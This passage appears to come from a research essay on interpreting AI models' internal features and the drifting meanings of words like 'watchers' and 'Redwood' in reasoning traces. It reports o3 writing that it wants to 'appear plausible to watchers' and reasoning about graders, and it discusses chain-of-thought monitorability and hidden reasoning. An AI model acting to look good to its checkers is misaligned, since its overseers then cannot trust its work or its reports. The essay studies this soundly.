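They demonstrated this with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, it fitted Pythia language models with 100% accuracy, even untrained ones with random weights. It also fitted small trained models that couldn't do the task.

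The test was too permissive here, since a random network has no procedure for finding the recipient of a mango. It helps to allow only linear maps, which came close to a perfect fit only for the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and whose success roughly followed the model's ability during training. It also helps to test a map on new names. A flexible map failed when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names that were not in its training data.

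Fitting the flexible map is like defending the gloss "undetached rabbit part" by repeatedly adjusting the translations of other words. A researcher can prevent this by fixing the map before testing new cases. A map trained on data may then fail, even though a complete remapping of a language would fit every new case.

Neither restriction is perfect. A model may represent some concepts in a form that no linear map can find, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model would at least show how much of the score comes from the map.

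### A different dictionary from each random start

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tests how much the random numbers a sparse autoencoder starts training with affect the features it learns. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and text, changing only these starting numbers. They then matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other. They counted the two as shared if the directions that detect them had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and so did the directions that rebuild them.

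| Model | Features in each dictionary | Shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 160M | about 33,000 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in no other. Smaller dictionaries, longer training and fewer active features all increased the overlap. Using a penalty like the one in the formula given earlier, instead of fixing the number of active features, also increased it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes that a dictionary's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee that its features are reproducible.

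Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations rather than a list of the features the model uses. There seems to be real indeterminacy about which dictionary is right. In the earlier example, the directions a and b rebuild the activation on "state" as exactly as a and a + b do. If later layers respond to a and b separately, that is a reason to prefer the first pair, but there may not be such a reason in every case.

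Even so, a given feature's gloss can be tested without reference to other dictionaries, since whether a direction responds to Supreme Court citations doesn't depend on whether another dictionary contains it. Keeping only features that recur across several dictionaries would remove much of the variation, but it would also discard some good features, and a recurring feature can still have a wrong label. The variation most weakens claims that a feature is absent. An auditor who finds no feature for deception may have missed it only because of the dictionary's random starting point.

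### Knowing the concept but not the attitude

Suppose all these tests go well, and researchers know that one state stands for killing and another for humans. Chalmers points out that a model with both states active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". To tell these apart, researchers need to know how the concepts combine into a proposition, something that can be true or false or that a model can aim at. They also need to know the model's attitude to the proposition. A model that represents a war breaking out may believe it has happened, want it to happen, or suppose it for the sake of argument.

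Some methods do recover propositions. Jiahai Feng and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers applied to activations, to recover facts such as "Greg lives in Italy", using a part of the activation that links a name to its country. Kenneth Li and colleagues studied a network trained on the board game Othello. Their probes could identify whether a given square held a black or a white piece. When they changed the activation to represent the piece as white, the network made moves consistent with the altered board.

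A proposition edited into a model may not play the full role of a belief. Kevin Meng and colleagues altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But the altered model didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would normally agree that Rome has a tower by that name.

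Attitudes are harder still, but interventions can in principle distinguish them. Chalmers gives the example of a thermostat that represents the current temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, so the heating is on. A researcher can set either the represented temperature or the target to the same new number.

| New number | In place of the current temperature | In place of the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
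| 50 | heating stays on | heating goes off |
| 75 | heating goes off | heating stays on |

"75 degrees" means the same temperature in both places but has opposite effects. The principle is that a system wants something if it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. Changing a belief should therefore change which action the system takes towards the same goal, and changing a goal should make it use the same beliefs to pursue a different one.

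A feature labelled "deception" could mean that the model is reading about a lie, suspects the user of lying, or intends to lie. If the feature represents suspicion, suppressing it should make the model more trusting. If it represents an intention to lie, suppressing it should make the model's own statements more honest. If it represents only the topic, suppressing it should change what the model writes about but not how honest it is. These tests need situations in which the model has something to gain from lying, because a model that would tell the truth anyway would give the same answer whichever gloss was correct.

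Some philosophers deny that models have beliefs or desires. Chalmers avoids that dispute by using a looser notion that requires no mind and applies even to a thermostat. The practical aim is then a "thought log", a running record of the propositions a system represents and its attitude to each. Chalmers finds no current method that comes close. To use probes, researchers must already know which propositions are true, and probes don't obviously extend to goals. Sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts, and some of their features may not even be concepts. A "sycophancy" feature, for example, could reflect a habit of flattering people without any concept of flattery. Reasoning traces come in whole sentences and often include goals and probabilities, but Chalmers warns that they can misrepresent the process behind an answer and probably leave out much of it.

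## Words in reasoning traces that have left ordinary English

A reasoning trace is a useful record of a model's goals only if its readers know what the words mean. Readers usually assume they do when the trace is in English. In one trace, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model o3 wrote "we also want to appear plausible to watchers" and added that the watchers might run tests. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) takes "watchers" to mean people who might be looking at the trace. But the word could also mean whoever checks the model's work without seeing the trace, since people run tests on results.

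### Familiar words for things outside the story

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI followed several such words through a part of o3's training that used reinforcement learning to make the model more capable, before safety training began. They gave successive saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, the same five test scenarios, including an impossible programming task and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They counted how often "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" referred to something outside the scenario's story, such as whatever would grade the model. Early checkpoints rarely used these words. Later ones used them more, and a larger share of the uses referred to something outside the story.

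The meaning of "Redwood" broadened more loosely. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, but in these scenarios the model wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", generally in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. Some uses concerned mine safety or something called "PharmaQualityBot", mostly when the model was recalling, or perhaps inventing, similar tasks. The evaluator METR noticed that GPT-5 sometimes attributed tests to organisations that hadn't written them, such as Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya reply that this may not be a mistake, because the model seems to use the name for nearly anything related to AI safety or evaluation, much as British speakers call any vacuum cleaner a hoover.

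Schoen and Nitishinskaya conclude that the meanings of some terms changed. The counts alone don't establish this for "watchers". In English, a watcher is anyone who watches, and during the same training the model reasoned more and more about how its scenarios were graded. It could have kept the ordinary sense and just had more occasion to apply it to graders. "Redwood" is better evidence of a new meaning, since the ordinary name doesn't cover mine safety. But the model might instead have a false belief about who wrote the test. Davidson described this choice between odd meanings and odd beliefs. If the model called something "a Redwood test" in a trace and also named another organisation as its author, that would favour the odd meaning.

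Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read extensively to find these words. The words "illusions", "overshadow" and "marinade", which o3 sometimes repeats where they make no sense, are much easier to find. Researchers can compare how often each word occurs in traces and in ordinary web text, then look at the words whose frequencies differ most. According to 1a3orn, "marinade" was over 8,000 times as frequent in o3's traces on science questions as in normal text. Researchers can tell from such a count that "scoreboard" is unusually common, but not what it refers to. Someone reading the trace may not notice anything wrong, because "scoreboard" makes sense in a sentence about a game.

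### Language drift and three theorems

Many researchers suspect that such changes come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and whatever it wrote on successful attempts becomes more likely. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study what this does to a model's language. They define the language drift of a model π as

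LD(π) = average over prompts x of Σ P(z, y | x) · ln [ P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x) ]

where z is a trace and y an answer. P is the probability that people would write that trace and answer, and π is the probability that the model would. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence again, with human language as the starting point. Nobody can calculate P, but the proofs need only assume that it exists.

According to the first theorem, this kind of training puts no limit on drift, because the reward depends only on the answer and not on the trace. In the proof, a model writes the least human-like trace possible, followed by the right answer, on a growing share of its attempts. Its reward never falls below the starting level, while its drift grows without limit.

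According to the second theorem, drift has an upper limit in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example traces. A model that moved too far from human language would also move away from the examples. The limit may be too high to matter in practice, because it depends on the largest ratio between a text's probability in human writing and its probability in the examples, and that ratio could be enormous for long traces.

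The third theorem is that any limit on drift also limits reward, because a model allowed to drift further can always score higher. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't keep traces readable without harming performance. But LD covers answers as well as traces, so a model can drift in its answers while its reasoning stays the same.

Suppose that people always reason correctly about some question but miscopy the final number 10% of the time. A model writes exactly the same traces as people do, with the same probabilities, and copies the number correctly with probability q. Its drift is

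0.9 · ln(0.9 / q) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / (1 − q))

| Chance that the model gives the right answer | Drift |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 |
| 99.9999% | 1.06 |
| 100% | infinite |

A model that never miscopies has infinite drift, even though its traces are all in ordinary English and the words keep their usual meanings. Likewise, the ideal model in the proof has infinite drift simply because all its answers are right, whatever its traces look like.

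Sullivan and Koller know that drift can come entirely from the answers, but they argue that this still counts as a change in language. On a problem that people usually get wrong, they say, a model with human-like traces would have to follow a wrong trace with a right answer, so the trace could no longer mean what it used to. But the model could instead write a correct solution in plain English. The measure counts this as drift too, because people rarely write correct solutions to problems they can't solve, even though they can often read them. The theorem holds for the quantity it defines, but it doesn't show that better reasoning has to be harder to read.

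Sullivan and Koller did not test whether making traces more readable lowers a model's performance in practice. They cite DeepSeek's report that penalising a model for mixing languages in its traces made the traces more readable but slightly lowered its performance.

### Thirty small models and their readers

Sullivan and Koller's experiment compares the two kinds of training. They trained small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. They ran each kind of training five times on each model, with different random seeds, for 30 runs in total.

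To measure legibility, they cut each trace off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three other small models read the partial trace without the question and guessed which answer the first model went on to give. A guess counted as correct if it matched that answer, even if the answer was wrong. The method is similar to the one in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026), where a weaker model continues a partial trace.

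In the table, a negative difference means traces were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. The differences are areas between two curves, so they show direction and relative size, not percentages.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training | Difference in legibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
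| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 |

The differences hardly changed when Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints with similar accuracy. They explain the exception by what Qwen had to learn. Before training, it often answered correctly and then kept writing new questions, so most of its improvement came from learning to stop, whereas Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve the problems. Sullivan and Koller therefore propose that drift is a side effect of learning something new.

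This is plausible, but the evidence is a comparison of Qwen with two other models, and Qwen differs from them in more than how much it had to learn. The legibility test also measures more than language. If the last calculation in a trace doesn't come until the final line, a reader has little to go on at the halfway point, even if every word is ordinary.

The example traces are mostly readable, but some have odd details. After reinforcement learning, a Llama model wrote "2 - 25 = 23" for a problem in which one person had two fewer jewels than another, who had 25. The model probably copied the order from "2 fewer than 25". A linguist might also consider whether the minus sign had come to mean "taken from", but this is less likely because a Llama model with the same kind of training wrote "$100 - $30 = $70" in another trace.

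The problem in the second trace is about a man who adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer, who charges $100 but gives him a 30% discount. The model calls the $100 "the cost of the dog". Sullivan and Koller interpret this as a change in what the words refer to, but it could also be shorthand, since the problem gives no other price. A problem that gave separate prices for the dog and the grooming would show whether the model could distinguish them.

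### Runs that drift apart

Sullivan and Koller also had each run's traces read by the four other runs of the same model with the same kind of training. Llama runs trained by reinforcement learning followed one another's traces less well than supervised Llama runs did (a difference of −0.17). Gemma showed the same pattern (−0.09), while Qwen showed the reverse (0.56). Sullivan and Koller conclude that when reinforcement learning causes drift, each run drifts in its own direction, so even a model with the same training may follow another's traces poorly.

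The supervised runs had an advantage here because they had all learned to imitate the same examples. If reinforcement learning made traces harder for everyone to read, the other runs would also have trouble with them, even if no run had developed its own way of writing. A fairer test would compare how well a run predicts an answer from its own partial trace and from another run's. A large gap would be good evidence that the runs had developed different ways of writing. Until someone measures this, it is safest to assume that a gloss established for one model may not hold for another, even a closely related one.

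### Do the odd words do any work?

The odd words are worth glossing only if they contribute to a model's reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose removed the illegible parts of several models' reasoning traces. Sullivan and Koller report that performance fell considerably, and infer that the models could use text that people couldn't read.

Jose was more cautious in a comment on 1a3orn's essay shortly before the paper came out, suggesting that odd words have come to help the reasoning indirectly, perhaps by giving the model extra steps in which to compute, rather than carrying the reasoning themselves. Jose expected removing them to make performance worse, "though not much worse", and pointed out that a model may do worse just because a trace without its usual words is unfamiliar.

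1a3orn lists possible explanations for strange traces and what each one predicts.

| Explanation | Prediction |
| --- | --- |
| A new language that is more efficient for the model | removing the odd words does great harm |
| Leftovers that training rewarded because they happened to accompany good reasoning | removing them does little or no harm |
| Filler that helps the model abandon a repetitive line of thought | removing them does some harm, and they come in large blocks |
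| Aimless drift | penalising them costs nothing |
| A clash between two learned habits | they appear mostly on unusual questions |

1a3orn thinks a sixth explanation, that models choose strange words to hide their reasoning, is unlikely. "Marinade" appeared somewhat more often on ordinary science questions than in tests of alignment, where a model would have more reason to hide something.

Several models as capable as o3 write traces in nearly normal English, and in 2026 researchers began to argue about what this shows. Some think strange wording is an accident of how OpenAI trained its models. Others reply that developers may have trained the readable models to write that way, as DeepSeek did with its penalty, so their traces can't show what reinforcement learning does when nobody intervenes. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer did this, because most developers don't publish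 enough about their training.

Some apparent shorthand is inefficient. On puzzles about animals, DeepSeek V3.2 abbreviated "dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens, while "dog" takes one. That looks more like an imitation of people's hurried notes than an efficient language.

Both sides can be right, because they are often talking about different words. The repetitions of "disclaim" and "illusions" are much rarer in traces from before o3's safety training, when "watchers" and "Redwood" were already common, so they are probably leftovers from that training. "Watchers" has a grammatical role in sentences about what to do next, so it more likely affects what the model does. Replacing one word at a time with a plain phrase would be more informative than removing all the strange text at once, because it tests the two cases separately and keeps the sentence intact.

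### How common such wording is now

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what three leading developers report about their models' traces. All three developers give some evidence of legibility, but they define and measure it differently. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon's traces as legible. In a report on a recent incident, OpenAI printed plain-language translations beside excerpts from its agents' traces, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals.

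Davies and Bearman recommend a common scale for legibility, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). A language model would apply it, after researchers had checked the model's ratings against people's. The scale would track garbled text well, but it would miss a word like "scoreboard" used in a new sense, because a reader who took the word in its ordinary sense would find the trace easy to follow. Researchers therefore couldn't use even a perfect legibility score to work out how common shifted meanings are.

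More detailed counts exist for the answers that models give users. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, collected chats, coding sessions and essays from current models. All nine of the more advanced models used rare word combinations more often than people do. They also more often paired verbs that normally need a living subject with lifeless ones, as in "this asymmetry bites", and they turned nouns into verbs, as in "calendar it".

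To check whether the subject matter was responsible for these features, Clark and colleagues translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps the content but changes the wording. Most of the features became less common. Translation tends to make any text plainer, so the comparison with human writing is still needed. In a separate experiment, a model trained to write briefly began to prefer shorter, less human-like constructions, including kinds absent from that training.

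The trend is mixed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features. But an unusual use of a word can still have a clear meaning, as in "calendar it", so none of these figures measures how often words have shifted in meaning.

### A field linguist's entry for "watchers"

A linguist would begin by collecting every use of "watchers" from several checkpoints, with the surrounding text. For each use, they would note who the watchers could be, what they can do, and whether the task's story mentions them. The collection should include traces about chemistry or birds, as well as places where the model wrote "grader" or "monitor" instead.

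The next step is to write down rival glosses. Two are the ordinary sense and 1a3orn's "people who might read the trace". The sentence about running tests suggests a third, "whoever checks the work". One commenter on 1a3orn's essay thought the word sounded religious, as if it referred to beings like those in some fiction who police people's thoughts. Another commenter thought this reading was too sophisticated, since anyone who writes down their thoughts might suppose that someone will read them.

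The linguist can then write trace openings that establish different facts, stop each one where "watchers" could come next, and measure the probability the model assigns to the word. The table shows which openings should make the word likely under each gloss.

| What the beginning establishes | Anyone who watches | Readers of the trace | Checkers of the work | Judges of thoughts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
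| Guards in the story watch a gate, and nobody reads the trace or checks the work | yes | no | no | no |
| A colleague reads the trace, and nobody checks the work | yes | yes | no | no |
| A program checks the work, and nobody reads the trace | no | no | yes | no |
| The task is a moral choice, and nobody reads the trace or checks the work | no | no | no | yes |

Each gloss predicts a different column. If the word is likely in the second and third rows but not the first, it may mean "whoever oversees the model", which is close to how Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe it, or it may have two senses. The beginnings should be minimal pairs, alike in length and style, and the linguist needs to compare each result with the result from a version where nobody watches, reads or checks anything. The linguist also has to make sure the model accepts the stated facts. If it writes about hidden tests after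 reading that nobody checks the work, the third and fourth rows no longer differ as intended.

These contexts show when the model uses the word, but not whether the word affects anything. To find out, the linguist takes real traces, replaces "watchers" with a plain phrase for each gloss, and lets the model continue many times from that point. The figures here are invented.

| Change to the trace | Continuations that reach the original decision |
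| --- | --- |
| none | 70% |
| another noun replaced by a close synonym | 69% |
| "watchers" replaced by "whoever checks the work" | 68% |
| "watchers" replaced by "people reading these notes" | 41% |
| "watchers" replaced by "the guards" | 35% |

This result would support "whoever checks the work", because that phrase leaves the model's behaviour almost unchanged while the rival phrases change it more. If every row were near 70%, the word would probably have little effect in these traces, as the leftover explanation predicts. If even the close synonym changed the decisions, the model would be reacting to any edit, and the test couldn't show which gloss was better. A phrase can also preserve the model's behaviour but mislead people, like the machine-only synonyms that Hewitt and colleagues found. The linguist should therefore ask people who have read only the gloss to predict what the model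 will do.

The last step is to repeat the tests at different checkpoints. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) did this for "wait", which reasoning models often write before they reconsider a step. In Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released its checkpoints, "wait" was nearly absent after the first stage of training but appeared about four times per thousand tokens after a later stage that included reasoning traces. Both stages came before any reinforcement learning, which many people had credited with teaching models the word. In 17 of 18 other cases where the starting model lacked the word, it was still nearly absent after reinforcement learning.

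Kou and colleagues also tested what the word signals. They gave each checkpoint the beginning of a correct solution and a copy with one arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within two sentences.

| Checkpoint | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| after reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

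"Wait" was a sign that something might be wrong both before and after training. After training, it distinguished errors from correct steps more reliably, but it also became more common after correct steps. Its frequency more than doubled, so someone who only counted the word might have guessed that its meaning had changed. Kou and colleagues also warn against letting a language model classify the uses unchecked. Real revisions became rarer during training according to one of their two judging models, but more common according to a panel of people.

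The same comparison would show whether "watchers" took on a new meaning or the model only wrote about its old one more often. Researchers would give an early and a late checkpoint the same opening passages. If both gave the word a similar probability after each passage, the rise that Schoen and Nitishinskaya counted would come from the model writing more about graders. If only the late checkpoint gave it a high probability in passages where a program checks the work and nobody watches, the word's meaning would have changed. Outsiders can't run this test on o3 because OpenAI hasn't released its checkpoints, but they could look for similar words in open models such as Olmo 3.

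If the tests favoured "whoever checks the work", the dictionary entry might read:

In o3's reasoning traces from late in capabilities training, **watchers** means the people or programs outside the task that will check the model's work. The word doesn't cover characters in the task's story, or readers of the trace unless they also check the work. Earlier checkpoints use it in its ordinary English sense. Other models have not been tested.
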